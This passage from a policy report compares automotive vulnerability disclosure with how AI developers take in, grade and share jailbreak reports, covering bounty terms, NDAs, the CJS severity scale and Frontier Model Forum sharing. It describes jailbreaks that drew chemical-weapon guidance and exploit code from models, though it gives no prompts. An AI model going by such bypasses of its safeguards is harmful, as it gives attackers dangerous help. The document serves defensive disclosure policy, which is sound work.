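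| Google, product feedback | Any user | Unsafe or unlawful answers | None | — | — | No promise of action |
| Meta | No jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks excluded from bounty | None | — | — | — |
| SpaceXAI, safety email | Anyone | Model problems, which its bounty excludes | None | — | — | — |

Pay also differs by type of flaw. OpenAI's separate security bounty now pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical flaw in its software, or up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Ordinary critical flaws in its main products earn at most $30,000 before bonuses, less than a universal biological jailbreak. OpenAI therefore gives jailbreaks some weight, but its highest rewards are for conventional software flaws. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, some finders might sell jailbreaks on a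 black market.

### Why finders struggle to report

Researchers who want to report a flaw often don't know where to send it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran four of them, and the rest belonged to public bodies, incident databases and other organisations. Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine experts who worked for AI developers. In some sessions, security researchers filed reports on real flaws they had already found, so the team could see where the researchers had trouble with the form.

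The study found five design problems:

1. Reporting channels are hard to find, and their procedures are unclear. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.
2. The systems disagree about which flaws they cover and how to classify them. Google's AI bounty, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three.
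3. The forms collect inconsistent information. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53.
4. Reports do not move easily between organisations, so a finder may have to fill in several forms about one flaw.
5. Finders get little guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children. Only one of the 12 systems provided any.

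The third problem, which affects how quickly staff can start work, is that most forms asked only for the model or left other details to a free-text box. Developers told the team that they also needed to know the model's version, how the user reached the model and the user's location. A jailbreak might work through the programming interface but fail on the website, so staff who tested only the website could wrongly close the report. A carmaker would have similar trouble with a report that named the car but not its software version.

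Finders wanted short forms, while recipients wanted detailed ones. The team's own system, also called FLARE-AI, is meant to satisfy both, with six required fields and further questions that depend on the first answers. A finder can send one submission to several organisations, or download the report and send it privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the tool, released in July 2026, as an early step that depends on developers choosing to take part.

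FLARE-AI does well in the comparison, but the same team designed the tool and chose the criteria. A better test would be whether reports made with it reach the right engineers sooner. In the survey, nine of the 12 systems allowed public disclosure. The Anthropic and OpenAI systems among the nine are the companies' security channels, and their private jailbreak programmes have much stricter terms.

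Some channels have changed since the consultation. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed an older disclosure programme and directed people to its bounty instead. Changes like this make a shared form more useful, as long as somebody keeps its list of recipients up to date.

### Reports that get no answer

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. The message included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automated reply.

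This is one finder's account of his own report, so it does not show how often SpaceXAI ignores finders. The company may have fixed the flaw without telling him. But a finder who hears nothing cannot know whether the company fixed the flaw or never received the email, and may decide that publishing the jailbreak is the only way to get a fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's product feedback. Users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they cannot explain the method that produced it and get no acknowledgement. A separate form for reporting unlawful content carries a warning that submitting a report does not guarantee action. Both tools collect complaints about single answers, so they are suited to reporting an offensive joke but not a technique that works on hundreds of dangerous questions.

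Even established testers have difficulty. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many developers and finds that they listen, but they dispute how serious its findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. In the private bounties, the company that pays the reward also grades the jailbreak, often against criteria the finder has not seen. A high grade costs the company money and may embarrass it if it has advertised the strength of its safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let finders appeal to an independent expert.

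A company that grades reports about its own models may still grade them correctly. Software companies also assess many of the bugs they pay for, and a developer knows things about its safeguards that an outsider does not. But an appeal would take little effort and would guard against wrong grades in the few cases where a finder claims a universal jailbreak and the company disagrees.

Fear of liability might also discourage replies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of known risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. If so, a company that acknowledges a jailbreak creates evidence against itself. This explanation is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that it accounts for any particular failure to reply.

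An audit like the one carmakers face could reduce this incentive. A carmaker with no record of investigating outside alerts could fail Italy's audit. If an AI developer's auditors demanded a similar record, the developer would also take a risk by ignoring a report.

### What non-disclosure agreements protect

Anthropic and OpenAI require participants in their private jailbreak programmes to sign NDAs. Some secrecy is justified, because a universal jailbreak posted online could help people obtain weapons instructions from every affected model until the developers respond. The answers a researcher collects as proof can also be dangerous to publish, even after the developers fix the model.

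The agreements cover much more than prompts and answers, however. Anthropic's bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. Taken literally, this would stop a researcher from saying that a jailbreak had existed, even a year after Anthropic fixed it. OpenAI's also covers findings and communications, which, taken literally, would stop a researcher from saying how long OpenAI took to reply.

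A participant may find a jailbreak in one company's model that also works on a rival's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether the NDA allows the participant to warn the rival. They would add explicit exceptions for such warnings and for telling governments. Without these exceptions, the first company could fix its own model while the rival, unaware of the jailbreak, left its model producing dangerous answers.

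Some companies may readily consent to a warning, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no figures on how often either company refuses. But asking takes time, and the company that decides might prefer its competitors and regulators not to know.

Anthropic's policies are the best evidence that narrower terms can work. Its security bounty and cyber channel let researchers report similar flaws to other organisations. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it has worked to a 90-day disclosure deadline, with new timelines due in January 2027. It has therefore accepted that secrecy should end for flaws it finds, but its CBRN programme sets no date when secrecy ends for people who report flaws to it.

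CBRN findings may deserve a longer embargo than software flaws, but that does not justify withholding them from a government laboratory or another developer with the same problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an agreement that keeps full prompts and harmful answers secret but lets researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. This would retain most of the protection, but a skilled attacker might still reconstruct a jailbreak from a general description, so the parties would need to agree on the level of detail.

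NDAs also bind only the people who sign them, so someone who refuses to sign can still publish a jailbreak on social media. Users of the technology forum Hacker News objected to the terms of OpenAI's earlier biological bounty, and one who was interested in the subject thought signing was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence, though, of how many experts decline to take part.

HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* allow a company's own programme policy to override the platform's guidelines. A finder who knows those guidelines still has to read each programme's terms before submitting a report.

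### Whether jailbreaks suit bounty programmes

Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In a traditional bug bounty, a researcher finds a specific fault, an engineer repairs it, and the company pays the researcher. A jailbreak may instead reveal a general weakness in how the model was trained or in what its classifiers detect, so blocking the reported prompt could leave hundreds of variants working.

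Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. If so, one good report could greatly improve the safeguards.

Some of their other evidence supports Google's position, however. They cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. A company paying $50,000 for each could spend millions of dollars on variations of one weakness. Ordinary bounty rules could partly solve this. Anthropic's security bounty pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause, and a jailbreak programme could do the same, although people may disagree about whether two prompts exploit the same weakness.

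Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, takes a position between the two. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be clearly undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help towards near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce puts universal jailbreaks in this group and tells developers about them before publishing. It classes most other weaknesses in safeguards as behavioural flaws. The policy is therefore consistent with Google's position on most bad answers, but not on the most dangerous jailbreaks.

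Google also conflates paying for a report with accepting one. A slow or expensive repair might be a reason not to pay, but it doesn't justify leaving finders with only a feedback button. Google could accept detailed jailbreak reports without paying for them. General Motors began with an unpaid programme, even though cars often need repairs that take much longer than updating a classifier.

The number of reports is a stronger objection to open channels. Garland (2026) reports in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, an article about a freeze in that programme, that technology companies say they are receiving floods of poorly researched, AI-generated bug reports. A similar flood led GitHub, which hosts software projects, to split its bug bounty into public and private schemes, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated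 reports*.

AI developers could receive even more reports, since anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a model. But they can filter them well by running each submitted prompt many times on the named version and measuring how often it works before anyone reviews it. Staff would still have to judge whether the answers were dangerous and correct. In its security bounty, Anthropic already requires a working demonstration and lets staff close unverified AI-written reports. Rules like these discourage careless submissions without requiring an invitation, so the risk of many bad reports does not justify excluding uninvited researchers who have real ones.

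### A checklist for judging an intake channel

The following checks are based on lessons from the car programmes and on problems that AI researchers report. They apply to any developer that offers a frontier model to the public.

- **Access:** A stranger can find the channel from the developer's website and use it all year without an invitation. If there are several addresses, each policy gives the same one for jailbreaks.
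- **Scope:** The channel accepts jailbreaks for every kind of serious harm that the safeguards are supposed to prevent. If a paid programme covers only biological harm, the policy tells finders where to send the others.
- **Information:** The form asks for the model, version, means of access, location, full method and success rate. Finders can describe a technique as well as complain about an answer.
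- **Dangerous material:** Finders can submit prompts and answers securely. The instructions explain what they should redact and what they must never collect or send.
- **Protection:** The safe harbour names jailbreak testing explicitly. It covers account closures as well as lawsuits, and it does not depend entirely on the company's private view of the finder's good faith.
- **Secrecy:** Any NDA is limited to material that could help an attacker, sets an end date or a way to agree one, and allows confidential warnings to governments and other affected developers.
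- **Response:** A person acknowledges the report within a stated number of days. The finder later learns whether staff reproduced the jailbreak and what they decided.
- **Grading:** Finders can read the criteria before they submit. Somebody outside the team that built the safeguards can review a disputed grade.
- **Records:** The company logs each report, the time it took to reply and the reason for closing it. An outside auditor can compare the log with finders' own copies of what they sent.

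The list omits pay because an unpaid channel can still work, as the early car programmes showed. But a company that needs specialists to spend weeks attacking its safeguards will probably have to pay them. The secrecy and protection checks should count most, because a finder who has signed a broad NDA may be unable to warn anyone else, while one who simply gets no answer can write again.

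## Grading how serious a reported flaw is

After staff confirm that a reported flaw is real, they have to decide how urgently to deal with it. Carmakers rate how much harm an attack could cause and how easily someone could carry it out. On the most detailed public scale for jailbreaks, the grade also depends on whether attackers could already get the same help elsewhere, so it can fall without anyone fixing the flaw.

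### How carmakers rate a risk

UN Regulation No. 155 defines risk as the potential for a threat to exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and harm an organisation or an individual. Manufacturers must determine the level of each risk and decide whether they can accept it. They can score the risks using the method with five main steps in Clause 15 of ISO/SAE 21434.

1. Identify the asset and the damage. An asset is something worth protecting, such as a brake command or the owner's location history. A damage scenario describes what would happen to road users if an attacker read, changed or blocked it.
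2. Rate the impact. Staff rate the harm as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four separate categories: safety, financial, operational (the loss of vehicle functions) and privacy.
3. Rate the feasibility. Staff trace the paths an attacker could take and rate each one from very low to high. They can consider the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment an attack needs, and how much access to the car.
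4. Combine the two. A table or formula of the maker's choosing turns impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, where 1 is the lowest.
5. Choose a treatment. The maker can avoid the risk by removing the feature, reduce it with a fix, share it through insurance or a contract, or accept it and record why.

Suppose someone reports that a carmaker's web portal lets anyone who knows a car's number plate register as its owner and unlock it. Researchers have found flaws of this kind in real portals. The asset is the server's ability to send unlock commands, and the damage scenario is that a stranger opens a parked car. Staff might rate the safety and operational impact as negligible, because the car is empty and still drives normally. The financial impact might be moderate, since a thief could take what is inside. If the portal also shows the owner's name and address and the car's location,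 the privacy impact could be major.

Feasibility is high because the attacker needs only a laptop and the car's plate number, which anyone in the street can read, and can work from another country. If the maker's table assigns a 4 to a major impact with high feasibility, the flaw is near the top of the scale. The maker could first avoid the risk by switching off remote unlocking on its server, then repair the ownership check and switch the function back on.

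In this example the privacy rating decides the result, although the report was about locks. A team that added or averaged the four categories would have given the flaw a lower grade. The wording of the damage scenario also matters, because staff who write it about one car may overlook that the same portal opens every connected car the company has sold.

### The American test of unreasonable risk

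Under the US federal vehicle safety statute, which has no five-point scale, a maker must recall cars with a defect that creates an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. A risk can be unreasonable before anyone is hurt. Fiat Chrysler recalled Jeeps and other models in 2015 after Miller and Valasek demonstrated an attack, although it knew of no injuries from such an attack.

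The portal flaw would probably not meet this test, because opening a parked car rarely causes an accident. A maker could therefore give it a 4 out of 5 and still have no duty to recall the cars. The answer would change if the portal could shut down the engine of a moving car. The American test is narrower than the engineering method because it covers only physical safety, but it has more serious legal consequences.

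### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. It developed the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that work on cyber defence. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

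Graders score a jailbreak on four axes. The table draws on the July draft and the shorter outline Anthropic gave when it announced Fable 5's return.

| Axis | What graders judge | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
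| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success within a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

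The grader first scores capability gain, which has a maximum of 4. If the score is zero, grading ends and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores and converts the sum into a provisional level. The final grade can be higher than this level but not lower.

Anthropic gives three examples of reasons a grader may raise a grade. The first is an output dangerous enough to require a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. The second is that the jailbreak has no quick fix because it exploits a fundamental ability of the model. The third is that the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed ones.

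Adding scores makes some sense if each point stands for multiplying a factor by a fixed amount. Adding points then corresponds to multiplying the factors, so a jailbreak that is twice as powerful and works on twice as many tasks is four times as bad. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, but a sum of scores can't reproduce this, so the scale needs its separate rule for zero gain.

The axes for capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain if its output would help someone already expert in cyberattacks, and lower if it would help only a novice. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A technique that needs hundreds of carefully adjusted prompts to produce an expert-level exploit would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output also reduces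 the capability gain. If most of the vulnerabilities a jailbroken model reports are false, finding the real ones takes an expert, and someone with that expertise has less need of the model.

Anthropic also published examples, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, summarised. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless SQL injection from common tutorials is CJS-0. (SQL injection means typing database commands into a form that expects ordinary text, and beginners learn about it early.)

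Scoring discoverability gives people who find jailbreaks an incentive to publish them. Posting a jailbreak online raises its discoverability score to the maximum, while reporting it privately and keeping quiet can lower the score to zero. This reflects the immediate danger fairly, but the finder who reports privately may wait longer for a fix. Developers could avoid this by calculating a second grade that assumes the technique will leak, and setting their repair deadline by the higher grade.

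### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, software that many programs use to record events. An attacker could send a vulnerable program a specially written line of text, and the program would run the attacker's code when Log4j recorded that line. The flaw became public in December 2021 and affected a huge number of systems.

If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. The technique might have scored nothing for breadth if it worked only on that vulnerability. The grader could still have raised the level, because Log4Shell was the kind of critical flaw in widely used software that Anthropic gives as a reason for doing so.

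If someone jailbroke a model today and got the same answer, the grade would be CJS-0, because Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it, so the attacker would gain nothing. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the grade differs because the tools available to everyone else have changed.

A jailbreak's grade can fall as competitors release stronger models, so a grade is meaningless without a date and a list of the tools that staff used for comparison. A jailbreak that was CJS-3 in March might be CJS-1 by September, and a slow developer could then argue that its delay hardly mattered. An auditor should judge the response by the grade that was correct when the report arrived.

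Careful finders can also get unfairly low grades. A responsible researcher might demonstrate a jailbreak on an old, public flaw such as Log4Shell to avoid creating a new exploit. The jailbreak would score zero on that evidence alone, even if the same prompt could get the model to help with flaws nobody knows about. Staff should try the technique on harder tasks before grading it.

### Other scales for jailbreaks

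In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The system is either a successor or a competitor to Anthropic's July draft. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy, which correspond closely to the draft's first three axes. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, because Anthropic had been drafting its framework with Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all Forum members.

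Ferreira compares the Forum's system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives software flaws a score from 0 to 10. Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that many organisations wrongly used the score alone to decide what to repair first. CVSS base scores do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The article points out that the US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision method that takes such circumstances into account.

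The CJS scale has a similar weakness because none of its four axes measures whether criminals are already using the jailbreak, although a grader could presumably treat that as a reason to raise the level. The axes also don't cover what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak is a very different event in a customer-service chatbot and in a model that can change a company's live systems. Carmakers have less trouble with this because a damage scenario already describes what the compromised part can do. A model developer often doesn't know how its business customers have connected the model, so those customers would have to do part of the grading.

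Other groups have built their own scales. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which covers many kinds of AI flaw besides jailbreaks. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI that Mozilla started, scores jailbreaks out of ten. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score rises with the number of models and vendors a technique affects and with how easily an attacker can adapt it to new topics. The score does not measure how much the technique helps an attacker beyond what existing tools already offer.

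A jailbreak that works on ten companies' models would score very high on 0DIN's method. The CJS scale has no axis for the number of affected companies, and a higher number could even lower the grade. If every frontier model gives the same dangerous answer to the same prompt, each developer can cite the others as existing tools and claim that its own model adds nothing. Graders can avoid this circular result by comparing a jailbroken model only with rival models whose safeguards are working.

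No public severity scale for biological and chemical jailbreaks is as developed as the CJS. In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed papers on biological safety thresholds and on ways to reduce misuse, but no severity scale for jailbreaks. Testers do measure how well safeguards resist such attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber help. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, that chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons.

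These figures help people compare models, but they do not help staff rank individual reports by severity. Developers could adapt the CJS axes, though capability gain would be the hardest to adapt. Staff can test whether a weaker model finds the same software flaw, but they cannot safely test whether laboratory instructions would have produced a working weapon, so that grade would depend much more on expert opinion.

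### Total harm or added harm

A carmaker does not reduce the impact rating of a portal flaw because thieves can already break windows. The stolen laptop is gone either way, and the rating describes that loss. On a scale like the CJS, the window would count, and the grader would have to work out what remote unlocking adds to it. (It adds quite a lot, since a thief could open thousands of cars silently.)

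Measuring added harm makes more sense for jailbreaks than for cars. A model's answer does damage mainly by giving someone knowledge or saving them work, so if a free scanner provides the same thing, blocking the answer protects almost nobody. Blocking it may also do harm, because defenders use the same answers to repair their software. Anthropic applies this principle to its classifiers as well as its severity grades. It wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, and to refuse to find those that only Fable 5 could.

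How serious a jailbreak seems can depend on whether the model is compared with others. Before Fable 5 was suspended in June, Amazon researchers found a method that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak was minor. Someone who judged only the output, as a carmaker would, could reasonably have been more worried that the model had written an exploit.

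However, grades can fall while the danger grows. If each new model helps attackers slightly more than the last, every jailbreak looks like a small step beyond existing tools and none gets a high grade, even though the total help available to attackers keeps growing. The car method is less exposed to this problem because staff compare the damage with a fixed description of harm. Its ratings tend to rise over time, because attacks become more feasible as tools get cheaper and more people learn to use them, and higher feasibility raises the risk value.

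A developer could record both a grade for total harm, which would show what an attacker can now do, and the CJS grade, which would show how much of that a fix could prevent. Governments have more reason to watch total harm, but the developer should order repairs by the CJS grade because it reflects what the company can change.

### What a grade obliges a company to do

Under UN Regulation No. 155, the deadlines for repairing a flaw depend on the carmaker's own rating of it, so that rating has legal consequences. In the United States, a carmaker must recall the cars if a flaw is found to pose an unreasonable risk.

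The CJS grade creates no legal duty, and the July draft sets no response times. Anthropic has said it will use the framework to decide how strongly to respond, but it promises immediate preliminary measures only for the most severe jailbreaks, so a CJS-2 or CJS-3 report has no deadline. Its example of a most severe jailbreak is one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, which is a very high bar for the only commitment to act immediately.

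The lack of deadlines is a bigger practical problem than any flaw in the scoring. Even a crude grade is useful if staff know that "high" means a week and "medium" means a month. Without a deadline, the finder has to guess how long to wait, however precise the grade is.

### Whether developers should grade their own jailbreaks

Speed is the best reason to let the developer decide how serious a flaw is. Its staff can immediately run the reported prompt on the affected version, inspect the classifiers and search past conversations for other people who have used the technique. Anthropic has announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. An outside panel would need access to the model and an explanation of the safeguards before it could begin, and a universal jailbreak might spread in the meantime.

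Confidentiality is another reason, because every additional person who sees a working jailbreak could leak it, and the model's answers that prove how serious it is may be more dangerous than the prompt. This concern matters most for the jailbreaks for which an independent opinion is most warranted.

The argument against letting developers grade their own models' flaws is that they benefit from low scores. Anthropic has promised to tell US officials about "significant jailbreaks", so if it judges a jailbreak insignificant, officials may never get the chance to disagree. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it grades will face the same doubts as a software vendor that scores its own bugs. It favors having an independent project run the scale, ideally OWASP's AIVSS, though Resilient Cyber's author acknowledges being a founding member of AIVSS.

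The Frontier Model Forum's proposal does not resolve this objection, because the Forum's members make the models. It could at least stop each company from inventing its own scale, which would make it easier to notice if one company regularly graded similar jailbreaks lower than the others did.

A company's interest in a low grade does not make the grade wrong, and people who report flaws have an interest in a high grade because it brings them money and attention. In the Amazon case, Anthropic's low grade had outside support. The software developer Simon Willison quoted an expert who denied that the researchers had bypassed any safeguard. The researchers had asked the model to fix some code and then turned its output, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the repairs, which is ordinary work for a defender.

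Carmakers grade their own flaws too, and they have a similar incentive to rate them low, because approval authorities concentrate their tests on the risks that the maker has rated as high. The difference is that regulators can check carmakers' ratings. An authority must examine the maker's documented risk assessment before it approves a car, and the maker must keep the supporting material available for at least ten years after production ends. In the United States, NHTSA can reach its own conclusion about a defect and order a recall over the maker's objection.

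AI developers could copy this arrangement without slowing their response. The developer would grade the report first and act on that grade immediately, recording the score on each axis, the date and the tools it used for comparison. A reviewer bound to secrecy could raise the grade later. The reviewer might work for a government institute or an independent testing organisation, as long as the developer could not replace a reviewer for disagreeing with it.

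The rule that a grade may be raised above the calculated level but never lowered below it offers less protection than it seems, because the same company chooses the scores used in the calculation. A biased grader can distort the result most through the capability gain score, since a zero there removes a jailbreak from the scale before anyone considers how broad or easy it is. An outside reviewer with little time should therefore start with the reports the developer graded CJS-0 and repeat the comparison with existing tools.

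## Telling suppliers, other developers and authorities

After grading a flaw, staff have to find out who else has it and tell them. Several car brands can share a flaw because they buy parts from the same supplier. One jailbreak can also work on several developers' models, but those developers usually have no common supplier with a list of companies to warn.

### A patch that got stuck in the supply chain

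PCA Cyber Security found four flaws in BlueSDK, Bluetooth software that the supplier OpenSynergy sells mainly to the car industry. The firm named them PerfektBlue. An attacker who combines them can run code on a car's entertainment unit, then track the car, record sound and copy the phone book. PCA demonstrated the attack on units from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda.

The attacker must be within Bluetooth range and, on the units PCA tested, must first pair with the car. heise online's *PerfektBlue* considered the danger much lower than the researchers suggested, since a victim normally has to accept the attacker's device. Volkswagen said that nobody could reach the steering or brakes this way. The article questioned that assurance because many known attacks on cars began in the entertainment unit.

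The slow delivery of the patch is more worrying than the flaws. PCA reported the flaws to OpenSynergy in May 2024. OpenSynergy confirmed them in July and finished its patches in September (Paganini, 2025, *PerfektBlue Bluetooth attack allows hacking infotainment systems of Mercedes, Volkswagen, and Skoda*). In early June 2025, PCA found that several models from a fourth carmaker were also affected and told its security team. On 23 June the carmaker replied that it had received neither an official notice nor a patch through its supply chain. PCA published its findings on 7 July without naming the company.

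OpenSynergy (2025) stated that it had supplied the patches to its customers in September 2024. That statement and the carmaker's reply can both be true. A carmaker often buys a finished entertainment unit from a company that bought the Bluetooth software from another, so OpenSynergy's customer may have been the company that built the unit. Each buyer also adapts the BlueSDK framework, so the patch may have needed reworking for each version. The published dates do not show which company failed to pass the patch on. CyberScoop's *Researchers identify critical vulnerabilities in automotive Bluetooth systems* reported that more than one carmaker still lacked the updates in June 2025.

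The supplier duties in UN Regulation No. 155 are meant to prevent such gaps, but a carmaker may have no contract with its supplier's supplier. In this case the researchers contacted a carmaker themselves, which was the supply chain's job. A supplier could avoid relying on researchers by asking each customer which carmakers use the part, and by treating a notice as delivered only when those carmakers confirm they have it.

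### How regulators and industry groups look for shared flaws

A regulator can also investigate whether other companies' products have the same flaw. Harman supplied the radios in the Jeeps and other cars that Fiat Chrysler recalled in July 2015, and it supplied other carmakers too. Six days after Fiat Chrysler filed its recall report, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Harman's products. According to the opening notice, reproduced by Autoblog (2015), NHTSA would first find out how similar the other radios were, and would look for security problems in them only if they were similar enough.

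Harman had already said that the hacked system was "unique to Chrysler" and that it had informed its other carmaker customers and NHTSA, according to SC Magazine's *Harman Kardon claims only Chrysler vehicles may have vulnerable system*. NHTSA took five months to reach the same conclusion about the system. It found that the units in Audi, Bentley and Volkswagen cars used different hardware and software. Audi, for instance, put its wireless services on a separate module and used a gateway to separate the car's networks, as *Queries Closed Into Chrysler and Harman Radio Hacking* explained. NHTSA closed the inquiry in January 2016 because it saw no reason to suspect the same vulnerabilities in the other makers' units, according to Hackett (2016), in *Jeep Hacking Defect Found Not to Affect Volkswagen and Audi*.

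NHTSA's inquiry was worthwhile even though Harman was right that its other products were safe. Harman had a commercial interest in saying so, and until NHTSA checked, owners of cars with those products had to trust Harman and the carmakers.

Carmakers also warn each other through Auto-ISAC, the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which the industry set up in 2015. Its members, who include parts suppliers, share information about vulnerabilities, attacks and emerging threats, as well as analysis and advice on countermeasures. A member can learn about a flaw in a rival's car and check its own cars before an attacker does. NHTSA encourages companies to join. Auto-ISAC's warnings do not replace notice from the supplier, because a carmaker still needs the supplier's patch to fix a flaw in the supplier's software.

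### One jailbreak, several developers

Jailbreaks transfer between models for a different reason. Developers train their models separately, but on similar kinds of text and with similar methods, so the models can have similar weaknesses. Someone has to try the jailbreak on each model to find out which are affected, because there is no parts list to check.

That test takes much less work than NHTSA's inquiry. A developer with a working prompt could try it on its rivals' public models in an afternoon, if their terms of use allow this. If the prompt worked, it would show that the rival's model is vulnerable too. A failure would be weaker evidence than NHTSA's comparison of hardware was, because a slightly different wording might still work.

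Open-weight models present a closer equivalent of the BlueSDK problem, because companies often adapt them and build them into their own products. If the original developer releases a version with better safeguards, each company has to adopt it, and the developer may not know who those companies are. A business that uses a hosted model usually gets the new safeguards automatically.

Longpre and colleagues examined reporting systems for AI flaws and found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even where several models could plausibly have the same weakness. The finder therefore has to tell each company. If a non-disclosure agreement prevents that, the developer that received the report may be the only one able to warn the others.

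### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

The largest American developers do have a private arrangement for such warnings. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six companies in the initial pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

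- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, for which the Forum gives jailbreaks as an example
- threats, such as who is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model and how
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Recipients may use the information only for listed purposes, all related to safety or security. A company that learns of a jailbreak affecting a rival's model can use it to improve its own classifiers or test its own models, but presumably not to criticize the rival's safeguards in advertising. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which might otherwise discourage companies from sharing.

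The Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It does not say how many jailbreaks the members shared, how quickly, or how many worked on another company's model. Its account is compatible with the finding by Longpre and colleagues, since confidential sharing would leave little evidence for outsiders. But nobody outside the group can tell whether a member that received a universal jailbreak told the other five within days, or at all.

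SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not among the six. The Forum plans to bring in other frontier companies and is exploring how to share information with governments. Until they join, other developers could remain unaware of a jailbreak that works on every leading model, even after members learn of it through the agreement.

### Sending one report to many recipients

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, lets the finder do the notifying. When the finder names the affected model, the tool suggests developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases to notify. The finder chooses the recipients, and the tool sends each of them the same report in a format their software can read.

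One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center, whose staff can contact companies the finder forgot or cannot reach. This is useful when a jailbreak seems to affect several models, but Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew about such coordinators.

The finder chooses which developers to notify, and may leave one out because they dislike the company or do not realise that a jailbreak also works on its models. The tool also does not produce reports in the form that regulators require, so a developer that receives a report still has to do its own legal reporting.

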